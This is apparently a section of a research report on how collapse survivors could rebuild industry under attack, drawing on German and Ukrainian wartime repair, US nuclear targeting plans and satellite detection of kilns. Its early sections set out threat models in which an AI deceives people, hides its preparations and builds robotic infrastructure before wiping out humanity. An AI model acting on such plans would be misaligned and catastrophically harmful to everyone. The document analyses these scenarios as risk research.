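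In the remaining scenario, an AI organises the manufacture of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred megatons of these gases could make the whole planet too hot for people, and they would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. This scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis, although the team wasn't sure what an AI would add to it. The harm could also outlast the opponent, leaving survivors with nowhere to farm even after the AI was gone.

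RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

A hostile AI's need to run without human maintainers matters most after a collapse. As a pandemic spread, some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them another way. By then the people who kept its power stations and data centres working might be dead too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's judgement that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

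An AI that only tries to stop people from rebuilding industry has an easier task than one that tries to cause extinction, but it still has to keep some machines working for as long as people might rebuild. RAND found that today's AI could not do this without people. That is encouraging for survivors too, though it is much weaker evidence about an AI that has prepared.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI in control could order some people to kill others and would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plan. That reply is strong if the AI has secured control and a lasting source of power and parts, but an AI whose stock of chips halves every ten years does have to hurry.

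### Would an AI wait until it could live without people?

A capable AI could foresee its own breakdown and delay the attack. Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, describes such a plan in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He assumes that the AI is not vastly more intelligent than people and can't build microscopic self-copying machines. It first takes power in one country, probably through human puppets so that other countries don't notice. Then it builds robots that build more robots, along with power supplies and hidden data centres. It attacks the rest of the world only once these are in place, using diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

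The order follows from the AI's weaknesses. It needs electricity all the time and people don't, so an early attack would leave it exposed to anyone who could cut the power. AI Impacts, a research group, similarly argues that an AI risks its own survival if it kills everyone before it can do all the work in its supply chain itself. The group adds that this risk matters only to an AI with long-term goals, and that people sometimes kill others and then themselves.

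Turchin guesses that the robotic industry might take about a year to build, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. He also thinks it would have to grow to roughly the size of today's world economy. Those two estimates are hard to reconcile, and an industry that large would be very hard to hide. Rival AIs could also use that time to take over other countries. An AI that feared a rival, or expected its owners to shut it down next month, might attack before it was ready.

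Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how near such an industry is in their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra, of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a self-sufficient AI as one that could maintain itself and keep growing if every person died. It would need mines, chip factories and power plants, and robots to run them. She thinks such an AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

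Cotra and Lee agree that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots and that these robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra believes the main obstacle is the robots' intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee puts more weight on hands, batteries and repairs, since a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week needs another robot or a person to fix it. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every worker in the chip industry vanished, restarting the factories could take decades, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on these skills, and that a more intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

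Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If that is even roughly right, an AI that caused a collapse now would cut off its own support. But an AI could be a serious opponent while still far from fully self-sufficient. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires growth, while an AI trying to burn down foundries for 30 years needs only a dam, a few thousand chips and enough drones to last that long. It might also keep human workers and direct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he expects it would take far more than a thousand workers. Those workers would need food, and some might escape and tell other survivors where the AI was.

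How the collapse began gives survivors a clue about how long the danger will last. An AI that planned the collapse and carried it out patiently probably had a way to survive afterwards. If people started a nuclear war for their own reasons, or an AI attacked in a rush, any AI still running is more likely to depend on a shrinking stock of parts. The clue is imperfect, because an AI can miscalculate, and a patient one could make its attack look like an ordinary war.

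### Could a human group last as long?

A human group has a large advantage over an AI because its members can grow food and have children. Its rifles can last for decades if maintained, but its vehicles, aircraft and modern radios soon run short of fuel and parts. A group that could strike across a continent before the collapse may therefore control only the area within a day's walk of its base a few years later.

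Members also die or leave. A group that wants everyone dead will have trouble recruiting survivors, and its members may reconsider once they have families. A group that opposes only industry has a better chance of lasting, since it can live by farming and raise its children to share its beliefs. Separate cells can't receive new orders without communications, but they may keep carrying out the old ones.

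Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army officer, kept fighting for almost 29 years after the Second World War ended, without supplies, recruits or contact with his commanders. The army had sent him to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to hinder the enemy and never surrender, and in 1945 he retreated into the hills with three other soldiers. One left in 1949, searchers shot another dead in 1954, and police killed the last in 1972 while he and Onoda were burning farmers' harvested rice. The group had killed as many as 30 islanders by the time Onoda surrendered in March 1974.

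Onoda's group shows that a few determined people can stay dangerous for decades with very few resources. It also shows the limits of what they can achieve, since Lubang's farmers kept farming and the group never came close to shutting down the island's economy. But the Philippines had a working government and police throughout. A village with one workshop and no police would be easier to terrorise, though it would probably have fewer supplies to steal.

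### How survivors could look for an answer

Survivors would first have to work out who attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this problem that RAND ran four times. Participants played senior US security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many doubted that current capabilities would be enough, and some thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had spread through so many systems.

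The exercise is only loosely comparable to a collapse, because the officials still had a country and their immediate concern was how to respond. But identifying the cause would be harder for a village that finds its forge burned down, since it has no intelligence service and the cause might be bandits, a rival village, a machine or a stray spark. The answer also affects how long the villagers should hide, because an AI with a working factory doesn't grow old as bandits do.

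Survivors can easily listen for radio signals, watch for lights at night and look for drones or freshly cleared roads without revealing themselves. Seeing a satellite is weak evidence, because a dead one still reflects sunlight, but one that changes its orbit is under somebody's control. Survivors could also light a furnace in an empty valley and watch from far away to see if anything comes. If nothing does, the opponent may be gone, or it may have recognised the trick and started looking for whoever lit the fire.

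An AI that has stopped running may not be gone for good. A copy could remain on a drive in a building without electricity until the AI's own machines, or people salvaging computers, restored the power. Survivors who were able to power old computers again would need to be careful about which ones they switched on.

Silence is weak evidence that the opponent is gone unless survivors would probably have noticed an active one. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the opponent is active or gone, and let *d* be the chance that an active opponent would reveal itself to them in any one year. After *n* quiet years, the odds that it is still active are (1 − *d*)^*n* to 1. If *d* is 10%, 20 quiet years reduce the probability from 50% to about 11%. If *d* is only 1%, the probability is still about 45%. Survivors who hide and never look out make *d* very small, so they can stay safe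 for a lifetime and learn almost nothing about whether the opponent is still active. Listening and watching raise *d* without much added risk.

### Hiding too long or emerging too early

Survivors can err by hiding from an opponent that has gone or by emerging while it is still active. Let *W* be the harm from a year of unnecessary hiding and *D* the harm from emerging too early. As a rough rule, emerging makes sense once the odds that the opponent is active fall below *W*/*D*.

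Suppose emerging too early does ten times as much harm as wasting a year. If survivors start from even odds and *d* is 10%, they would need about 22 quiet years before emerging. If the harm is a hundred times as great as that of a wasted year, they would need about 44. If *d* is 1%, they would need about 230 even in the tenfold case. The rule assumes that the opponent may disappear or the survivors may learn more while they wait. If neither can happen, waiting another year only postpones the attack.

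The case for caution rests mostly on the size of *D*. A settlement that hides a year too long can still emerge later, but one that emerges too early may not get another chance. If a settlement holds the last people alive, no ordinary benefit would justify much risk. If hundreds of settlements survive out of contact with one another, losing one is terrible for its people, but humanity could still recover, and any others that hear of the attack learn that the danger is real.

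*W* isn't small, though, and it can grow from year to year. Someone who ran a machine shop at 40 is nearly 70 after a delay as long as Onoda's, and apprentices can't learn to cast iron if nobody dares to light a furnace. Small groups in hiding also lose people to illnesses and injuries that a larger society could treat. A group that hides for long enough may avoid the opponent but lose the ability to recover.

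Onoda had plenty of evidence that the war was over. Leaflets announced the surrender in 1945, and aircraft later dropped letters and family photographs, but he and his companions decided these were enemy tricks. That suspicion was understandable for a man with intelligence training. He came out only after his former commander, by then a bookseller, travelled to Lubang and read him an order to stop fighting.

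People hiding from an AI would have better reasons for distrust than Onoda did, since the AI could imitate a friend's voice over the radio or forge a photograph. They might reasonably ignore every all-clear sent from a distance. Onoda believed his commander because he knew him and saw him in person. A hidden settlement might likewise need a messenger its members already knew to arrive on foot with news they could check.

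## What has happened to economies that were rebuilt under attack?

Survivors who emerge while the opponent is still active will have to build and repair things while expecting further attacks. No society has done this after a global collapse, or against a machine. The nearest evidence is the repair of German and Ukrainian industry under bombardment, American plans to slow Soviet recovery after a nuclear war, and the restrictions that foreign powers placed on industry in Germany after 1945 and in Iraq after 1990. Nobody carried out the nuclear plans. In the other cases, much of the world's industry stayed intact, so survivors of a collapse should expect to do worse.

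### The fuel plant at Leuna

Germany had little crude oil and made all its aviation fuel in synthetic plants, most of which used coal. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, inspected bombed factories, collected company records and questioned German leaders. Its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) puts the main synthetic plants' output at 316,000 tons a month before American bombers began attacking them on 12 May 1944. By September, output had fallen to 17,000 tons a month.

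The largest plant, at Leuna, had a smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. Bombers repeatedly stopped production there, and several thousand workers kept restarting it.

| Attacks in 1944 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Part of the plant was running again after about 10 days |
| 28 May | Production resumed on 3 June and reached 75% of capacity in early July |
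| 7 July | Production resumed after 2 days and reached 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | Production resumed after 3 days and reached 35% by 27 July |
| Seven attacks from 28 July to 7 October | The plant stayed shut until 14 October |
| 2 November (a small raid) | Output reached 28% by 20 November |
| Six more in November and December | Output was 15% in January and stayed there until nearly the end of the war |

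From the first attack to the end of the war, production at Leuna averaged 9% of capacity. Keeping it that low took 22 attacks, 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs. An opponent with a handful of drones could not repeat that campaign, but it would not need to if its target were a village ironworks with no guns to defend it and no repair crew of thousands.

Most of the damage was fairly simple to repair. *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical* (2012), a blog's copy of a report on the industry, attributes the stoppages mainly to broken electric cables, water pipes, sewers and steam lines. Repairs needed only moderate amounts of material but a lot of labour. Edmund Geilenberg, whom the government put in charge of restoring the fuel industry, had first claim on men and supplies. He used up to 350,000 people to repair, disperse and rebuild the plants, including at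 new underground sites. The underground and dispersal programmes were still unfinished when the war ended.

A simple calculation shows why the interval between attacks matters so much. Suppose each attack shuts a plant down completely for *d* days, and output then rises by *g* percentage points a day until the next attack, *T* days after the last. If the plant never gets back to full capacity, its average output, as a percentage of capacity, is *g*(*T* − *d*)² / (2*T*).

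After the attack of 7 July, Leuna restarted in two days and then regained about five percentage points of capacity a day. At that pace, an attack every 20 days would leave average output at about 41% of capacity. An attack every 10 days would cut it to 16%, and one every 5 days to less than 5%. Leuna's actual average over the year was lower than this pace implies because later repairs restored less of its capacity.

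Survivors would also repair things more slowly. If a small workforce needed 20 days to restart a plant and then restored one percentage point of capacity a day, an attack every 50 days would hold its average output to 9% of capacity, the same as Leuna's. A weak opponent could therefore do as much relative damage to a weak economy as the Allied air forces did to a strong one, if it could find the plant and keep attacking it.

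Unlike Leuna, Germany's ball-bearing factories had a long break between attacks. About half the country's bearings came from the area around Schweinfurt. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an attack in August 1943 cut production there to 35% of its previous level by September. In October the Americans sent 228 bombers, lost 62, and did not attack again for four months. The Germans used the time to disperse the industry, repair machines, and redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearing. Stocks covered much of the shortage, and the Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

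The attacks on fuel plants also damaged industries that the bombers had not targeted. The same plants made much of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which was used in both explosives and fertiliser. Monthly nitrogen production fell from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. Officials had given farmers 54% of the supply for the 1943–44 crop year and planned to give them 25% for the next, but later cancelled that allocation. The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because it relied on hydrogen from Leuna. Survivors might save effort by putting several processes in one plant, but a single successful raid could then deprive them of fertiliser as well as fuel.

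### What Germany gained and lost by dispersing its aircraft factories

Synthetic fuel plants were too large and complicated to split up easily. Aircraft factories were easier to divide because workers could make wings, tails and engines in different towns and assemble them elsewhere. In the last week of February 1944, American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on German aircraft plants, and that month the German government ordered the whole industry to disperse.

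According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), Otto Saur, the official in charge, planned to replace the German aircraft industry's 27 main plants with 729 small ones. The industry was using about 300 of them by the end of the war. Gilbert's *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946) gives the number as 329 and says the move took place in March and April 1944.

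German aircraft production rose during the bombing. The air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. But dispersal doesn't explain most of the increase. Before the bombing began, the industry had at least twice the plant and equipment it needed, and most factories worked only one shift. Managers had also planned the early 1944 increase months in advance. Survivors starting from almost nothing would have neither spare factories nor an expansion already under way.

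The inquiry estimated that bombing and its consequences reduced German aircraft production by about 18,000 between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany built about 53,000. It lost roughly a quarter of what it could have made. About half of the loss came from destroyed factories and half from dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. The inquiry thought the loss would probably have been as large or larger without dispersal. Dispersal was therefore worthwhile, but it substantially reduced output even in a country with railways and an experienced workforce.

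Dispersing Germany's aircraft industry made it much harder to find. Allied analysts expected Germany to produce 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the number it actually built, and they never located the small assembly plants that one company hid in forests. Direct attacks could no longer reduce the industry's capacity much.

Production was harder to run across so many sites. One industry leader estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers to move materials, inspect parts and keep track of production. Skilled managers had to supervise several places at once, and there were too few toolmakers to equip all the new workshops. Once Allied aircraft had wrecked enough of the transport system, parts stopped reaching the assembly plants. Villages that shared the work of making a pump would face the same problem if an opponent watched the road between them.

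Some companies tried to bring production back together underground. Daimler-Benz, the engine maker, moved machinery into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where damp damaged the machine tools and loose rock killed workers. In March 1945 an attack on a nearby railway bridge did no serious damage to the mine, but it cut the power cables and damaged the main waterworks and the access road. The managers concluded that an underground plant could work under air attack only if it had its own power, water, forge and foundry, a combination few refuges could provide.

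These programmes are also a poor guide to what free people could do, because some of Germany's speed came from coerced labour. Saur relied on threats to raise output, and *The Jägerstab*, published by the memorial site Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern, links the underground programme to the use of concentration camp prisoners when other labour ran short.

Machine tools survived bombing better than the buildings around them. Workers often dug heavy machines out of the rubble and got them running quickly, unless fire had destroyed their motors and controls. The Allies might have achieved more by attacking the few shops that forged crankshafts or cast special parts for jet engines. An opponent with time to study a recovering economy could look for such shops, and survivors may have only one of each kind.

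### Ukraine's power system since 2022

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system for longer than the Allies attacked German fuel. The IEA (2025), an intergovernmental energy agency, estimates that Ukraine had roughly 38 gigawatts (GW) of available generating capacity before the full-scale invasion of 2022, counting only power stations whose output operators can raise when needed. Within a year, occupation and attacks had halved this capacity to 19 GW, and by the IEA's figures it fell to 12 GW after heavy attacks in spring 2024.

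Crews restored some of this, but Russia attacked again. UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* (2026) summarises a study by the research project Green Deal Ukraine, which counted 5,796 strikes up to February 2026. At the worst point of the winter of 2025–26, conventional power stations could supply only 10.5–12 GW, while peak demand would have been about 18 GW. Operators kept the grid working by cutting off customers in turn and importing electricity.

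Repair lagged well behind damage that winter. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported on 5 March that Russia had damaged more than 9 GW of thermal and hydroelectric capacity since October and that crews had partly restored 3.5 GW. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has restored nearly half of the power generation Russia wiped out* later reported that more than 14,000 workers had restored 85% of the lost output at thermal power plants and 66% at hydroelectric ones. The overall figure in its headline is lower, probably because it also covers the plants that supply cities with both heat and electricity. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, says the destruction of those plants was so extensive that Ukraine had to race to repair or replace them before winter returned.

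Russia resumed its mass attacks as the next winter approached. On 3 November, it began its largest attack yet in 2026 on the energy system, stopping generation at three thermal plants belonging to DTEK, Ukraine's biggest private energy company, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026). Another attack, on 20 November, forced nuclear plants to reduce output. UNN's *Nuclear power plants reduced generation due to Russia's massive attack* (2026) quotes the energy ministry's complaint that Russia strikes restored facilities "again and again".

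DTEK's crews reconnected nearly 8 million households that month, more than in any earlier month of the war. UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026) adds that the company has had to repair some sites dozens of times. The household total reflects both how fast the crews work and how many people lost power, and it may include a household twice if its power went out twice.

The attacks also slow repairs. DTEK's crews have to wait for the army and the emergency service to declare a site safe, and long air-raid alerts keep them from working. On 10 November a Russian drone struck a repair team in Sloviansk and injured a worker (UA.News, *Russia has attacked energy infrastructure, causing power outages in eight regions*, 2026). People interviewed for the Green Deal Ukraine study estimated that critical infrastructure sites lacked 25–30% of the staff they needed. A settlement with three people who understood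 its generator would be in serious trouble if it lost one.

Ukraine has tried to make the system harder to destroy by building physical protection around equipment. This protection can stop fragments and some drones, but the study found that it is expensive and slow to build. It also works best with air defences, and the two were poorly coordinated.

Small generators spread across the country give an attacker more targets, each less valuable. The ministry counted about 900 megawatts of new distributed capacity over the winter, about 5% of peak demand. That can keep hospitals and water pumps running, but it can't replace several large power stations. Some parts of the grid can also run separately when the rest fails, and the study recommends much more of this. Small generators could matter far more to survivors with low demand than to Ukraine's factories and cities.

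Much of what kept Ukraine going came from abroad. The country raised the amount of electricity it could import from 1.7 to 2.45 GW over the winter, and foreign partners sent 114 shipments of equipment weighing about 1,700 tonnes, but some parts were scarce and took a long time to manufacture. Euromaidan Press' *Lights on, economy limping* (2026) cites an international assessment that put direct damage to the energy sector at close to $25 billion and the cost of rebuilding it at nearly $91 billion, 21% more than a year earlier despite ongoing repairs.

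Ukraine's experience is a better guide than Leuna's to what survivors could face from drones, which are cheap and can keep coming back for years. But Ukraine has an army that shoots many of them down. Survivors without an army would have to depend even more on not being found.

### American plans to delay Soviet recovery

National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which President Nixon signed in January 1974, made delaying an enemy's recovery an explicit aim of US nuclear war plans. If a nuclear war escalated fully, the United States would try to destroy the resources its enemy most needed for national and military recovery. The Department of Defense's *Analysis of Targets Pursuant to U.S. Nuclear Policy (NSDM 242)* looked for political, economic and military targets critical to the postwar power and recovery of the Soviet Union and China.

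Histories of the period usually say that the 1974 targeting guidance set a standard of destroying 70% of the industry that the Soviet Union would need to recover economically. Officers could use that figure to work out how many factories to target, but not how many years recovery would take.

In Germany, physical damage had already been a poor guide to lost production. Saur estimated that bombing had damaged 75% of the main airframe factories by March 1944, and some of them had lost up to 75% of their buildings, yet aircraft production rose that month. At Leuna, by contrast, broken pipes and cables could stop the plant even when its main machinery still worked.

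Recovery from a nuclear war was harder to predict, since nobody had seen a large economy recover from one. As part of a 1976 hearing, the U.S. Congress published a report by Boeing, the aircraft maker, on industrial survival and recovery after a nuclear attack. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains why knowing that machines had been protected would not be enough to predict recovery. Machine tools might survive under tons of rubble or in places too radioactive to enter. Officials might not know which tools were left or be able to move them to a factory. A threat of further war could divert whatever still worked into making weapons.

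The study concluded that nobody could predict whether the Soviet economy would recover. It also warned that if output fell too low to support the remaining population, the resulting deaths could equal those from the attack. Such a failure to recover would come from several shortages at once, so the percentage of factories destroyed doesn't describe it well.

Some government officials also had doubts about the measure. A nuclear policy review under President Carter recommended keeping NSDM-242, but officials still could not agree on some of its criteria for targeting in a general war. In 1980 a new presidential directive, PD-59, and the targeting guidance that followed put more emphasis on military forces, political leadership and industry that could support the fighting, and less on long-term recovery. That change also reflected new ideas about deterrence, so it doesn't prove that planners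 thought delaying recovery was impossible.

Their difficulty came partly from having to plan one enormous attack in advance. An opponent that persists after a collapse can avoid much of that problem because it can see which industrial plants are producing again and attack those, without forecasting the economy. It still has to decide which plants matter, but it can correct its mistakes later.

### Controls on industry in Germany and Iraq

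A power that occupies a country or controls its trade can restrict its industry without bombing it. In March 1946, the four powers occupying defeated Germany agreed on a plan to hold its industry to about half of its 1938 level. The plan capped steel capacity at 7.5 million tons a year and actual production at 5.8 million. It also banned the production of synthetic fuel, synthetic rubber, ball bearings and some other goods, although Germany could keep making several of them until it could import enough.

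Inspectors can find things that aerial cameras miss, and workers can remove machines that bombs would only bury. The Leuna plant had survived 22 air attacks before its Soviet occupiers dismantled parts of it. In the CIA's *Dismantling of the Leuna Plant, Merseburg, Germany*, an informant says they took apart one nitric acid plant until only the masonry remained, removed nearly all of the methanol plant and 34% of the ammonia plant, and shipped at least some of the equipment to Severodonetsk in Soviet Ukraine. If this one informant's account is accurate, the loss was more complete than most air attacks caused.

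It is hard to say how much the official limits alone slowed Germany, because shortages of coal, food and transport kept steel output in the western zones to about 3 million tons in 1947, far below what the plan allowed. That August the American and British authorities raised the steel limit in their zones to 10.7 million tons. They wanted Germany to pay for its own imports and help the rest of western Europe recover, and they increasingly saw the Soviet Union as the greater danger. The western powers dropped most of the remaining limits in the early 1950s.

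The United Nations Security Council stopped most trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and in 1991 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Many ordinary goods are also useful for making weapons. For example, chlorine disinfects drinking water but can be a chemical weapon, and a precise machine tool can make parts for a pump or a missile. In 1996 the council set up a system to monitor sales of these "dual-use" goods to Iraq.

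Iraq could use its oil revenue to buy civilian supplies from late 1996, but any member of the UN Security Council's sanctions committee could block a contract. By 2002 the committee had put more than $5 billion of contracts on hold, mostly because of American objections. Some of these contracts were for equipment for electricity, water and other civilian services. In May 2002 the council began allowing civilian goods through unless they appeared on a long list of items needing review. It ended the civilian trade sanctions in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the government.

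The weapons controls seem to have worked better than many governments believed. After the invasion, American-led inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had decayed since 1991. The harm the controls did to civilians is harder to separate from the harm done by the bombing of power stations in 1991 and by the Iraqi government's own decisions. But the long delays over civilian equipment show that a rule aimed at weapons can hold back much of a civilian economy when its enforcers are unsure what a machine is for.

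Trade controls would have little direct effect after a global collapse, because survivors would have few foreign suppliers to lose. An opponent could get a similar effect by guarding the places where survivors scavenge, such as warehouses, scrapyards and old power stations. It would need to watch those places continuously, as the powers controlling Germany and Iraq did with thousands of officials. The controls on both countries ended when the powers enforcing them changed their aims or replaced the government that the controls were meant to restrain, not because either country rebuilt faster than the controls could stop it.

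### What repairs took, and what survivors would lack

Germany's repair crews mostly needed labour, pipes and cable, while Ukraine's often need specialised equipment that few factories make, such as high-voltage transformers. Survivors using simple machines would be closer to Germany's position, since a village blacksmith can mend a water wheel with timber and iron. Simpler equipment would produce less, but survivors would be able to build it in the first place and repair it faster.

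Labour would be a tighter limit than it was in either country. Geilenberg's 350,000 people would outnumber the population of many plausible survivor societies, and anyone repairing a furnace can't farm. If a village of 200 needed 20 people for three months of repairs after each raid, it would have a tenth of its people, and a larger share of its working adults, unavailable for other work during that time. With several raids a year, even a productive workshop could take more labour than it saved.

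Dispersal has protected some industries better than others. It preserved much of German aircraft production because the parts were small, many managers already knew how to make them, and the railways kept running for most of 1944. It did little for Germany's fuel plants, which were hard to divide, and in Ukraine small generators have replaced only part of the lost generating capacity. Survivors could disperse tools, seed and grain mills fairly easily. A blast furnace or fertiliser plant would be much harder to divide, and each extra site would need another person who knew the process.

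Dispersal also works better when the sites don't depend on one another. If five villages can each make a complete simple plough, losing one leaves 80% of production. If each makes a different part, losing one may stop all production until someone else learns to make the missing part. For this reason, Germany often set up several sources for the same part, but it could do so because it had so much spare equipment.

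Ukraine would have had much more trouble rebuilding without outside help. Its partners supply money, machinery and electricity from places that Russia doesn't bomb. Wartime Germany had fewer allies, but it took workers, machinery and factory output from the countries it occupied. When the limits on West Germany's industry eased after the war, it had foreign customers and American aid. Iraq could buy from abroad again once its suppliers were allowed to sell to it.

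After a global collapse, survivors might get help from another settlement, but only if that settlement had something to spare and could deliver it without leading the opponent to both places. Leftover equipment could replace some imports for a while. A village might repair its generators with parts from an abandoned hospital or a nearby factory, but unlike DTEK, it could not order more when those ran out.

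## What could be rebuilt without being noticed?

Survivors who can't shoot down drones or order spare parts will depend heavily on the opponent not finding what they build. A society gradually becomes easier to detect as it rebuilds. An observer could easily miss a potato field but would probably notice a steelworks.

Nobody appears to have tested how well modern sensors would find a society rebuilding in secret. The nearest evidence comes from civilian programmes that look for fires, gas leaks, brick kilns and illegal mines, and from communities and workshops that a stronger power wanted to destroy. Most owners of brick kilns don't try to hide them from satellites, so the results for kilns probably overstate how easy a concealed one would be to find. But a column of smoke would stand out more in an empty country than in one full of factories.

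### How conspicuous each stage would be

| Stage | Main signature | How readily today's sensors find it |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Cleared land and regular fields | Easily for large fields, much less so for scattered gardens among trees |
| Charcoal and brick | Smoke, heat and felled trees | Easily for industrial kilns, with difficulty for a single small one |
| Iron | Heat, slag heaps and a large demand for wood | Easily for a blast furnace, with difficulty for a village forge |
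| Machine tools | Noise and a source of power | With difficulty if the workshop is indoors |
| Chemicals | Gases, waste heat and polluted water | Easily for a large plant, with difficulty for a few vats in a shed |
| Electricity | Light at night, dams and power lines | Easily for lit streets, with difficulty for machines running indoors |
| Radio | The transmission itself | Easily for any suitable receiver within range |
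| Electronics | Heavy power use, large buildings and constant deliveries | Easily for a chip factory, with difficulty for a repair bench |

The ratings are rough judgements, because researchers have measured only some of these signatures, and usually at a much larger scale than survivors would start with.

Farming has to come first, and its fields show roughly where people live. An opponent that objects only to industry may ignore farms, which would then offer some cover, since smoke from a small forge could pass for kitchen smoke.

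Ironmaking becomes harder to hide as it grows, mainly because it uses so much wood. Suppose a tonne of iron takes 5 tonnes of charcoal, a tonne of charcoal takes 6 tonnes of wood, and a hectare of woodland grows 4 tonnes of wood a year. A village that makes one tonne of iron a year then needs 7.5 hectares of woodland. A works that makes 300 tonnes a year, roughly the output of one British charcoal furnace in the early eighteenth century, needs 22.5 square kilometres. Survivors could avoid much of this demand for wood by forging scrap steel, which requires a hearth but no smelting.

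A machine shop is easier to hide than the ironworks that supplies it. Lathes and drills fit indoors, give off little heat and can run from a water wheel. A village that salvaged its steel from ruins could have useful machine tools and a signature close to that of an ordinary farm.

People can cover a lamp or muffle a lathe, but a radio transmitter has to send out a signal to work. If friends 100 kilometres away can hear it, an opponent at a similar distance may hear it too, so listening is much safer than transmitting.

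Survivors could repair old electronics in one room for years. Making modern chips takes a factory that uses as much electricity as a town and depends on very pure chemicals from many suppliers, so chipmaking would also produce most of the other signatures.

### What civilian satellites can find

Night-light satellites are good at detecting streetlights, but electricity used indoors is much harder to detect. The main American night-light instrument has pixels about 750 metres wide and can pick up the lamps of a single ship on a dark sea. In 2013 Brian Min and colleagues compared images from an older series of satellites with records of 232 electrified villages and 899 unelectrified ones in Senegal and Mali. The electrified villages were consistently brighter, mainly because they had streetlights, and brightness was only weakly related to household electricity use. A settlement that used its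 generator only for lights behind shutters might therefore look much like one without a generator.

Heat sensors have similar limits. NASA's older fire-detecting instrument, MODIS, routinely detects fires of about 1,000 square metres, and in very good conditions it can detect fires of about 100 square metres. Even those are far larger than a village furnace. Newer instruments can detect smaller fires, but thick cloud still blocks them.

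Small gas sources are also hard to find from orbit. In a study published in 2023, Evan Sherwin and colleagues released methane in a desert and asked five teams to detect it in satellite data. The teams identified 71% of the releases, the smallest of which was about 200 kilograms an hour, roughly what 17,000 cattle give off. An opponent searching a continent would not know where to look, as the teams did.

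Searches for brick kilns come closer to what an opponent would do, because they cover large areas and look for a basic industry. *Space to Policy* (2024) compares several. In one, people looked through Google Earth images of 32,000 square kilometres and found 1,142 kilns. Later projects used software, which found 11,000 kilns on the Pakistani part of the Indo-Gangetic Plain and 7,477 in 28 heavily populated Indian districts. The Indian search had a precision of 86%, so about 14 of every 100 sites it flagged were something else. Precision doesn't measure how many kilns the software missed.

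These methods now work over large areas. *Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes tests on more than 100,000 square kilometres in India, compared with 3,300 in an earlier project. Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, assembled over 1.3 million image tiles from five regions of South and Central Asia, with pixels 15 centimetres wide. One of their models also uses the layout of kilns, which would probably help less in finding an isolated kiln.

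A small workshop's chance of being noticed in overhead images depends heavily on pixel size. *SustainBench* (2021), a collection of test problems for software, provides free images of Bangladesh from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 metres wide. An industrial kiln 100 metres long would span ten of these pixels, while a village kiln two metres across would fill about 3% of one. In the images that Nazir and colleagues used, the village kiln would be about 13 pixels wide.

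Small mines can be easier to find than their size suggests, because digging changes the land and water around them. Cui, Camalan and colleagues looked for small gold mines in the Peruvian rainforest by using Sentinel-2 images to detect changes in the extent and quality of water (*Semi-supervised Change Detection of Small Water Bodies Using RGB and Multispectral Images*, 2022). Clouds often hide rainforest from ordinary cameras, but not from radar. *ELDOR* (2026), a dataset on illegal gold mining in the Amazon, cites a project that uses radar to produce near real-time alerts in Peru, and a separate study of land use at 80,000 mining sites around the world. Survivors would struggle to hide a reopened mine for long from an opponent with radar satellites.

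A few workshops in an empty continent would be harder to pick out than thousands of kilns in Bangladesh. *SustainBench* already lists the sparsity of kilns as one reason they are hard to find. Suppose a search covers a million one-kilometre squares, 20 of which contain a workshop. If the software finds 90% of the workshops and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other squares, it will produce 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. An opponent with thousands of drones could check them all quickly, but one limited to three flights a month, checking one alert per flight, would need about 28 years.

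### What would still work after the collapse

Almost all of these searches need working satellites, ground stations to receive the images and computers to process them. Many also need people. *SustainBench* describes an earlier map of Bangladesh's kilns that required buying images with one-metre pixels and checking the software's results by hand. An AI could do that checking, so losing the analysts would hurt a human group more than an AI. Neither could easily replace a satellite that had fallen out of orbit or stopped responding to commands.

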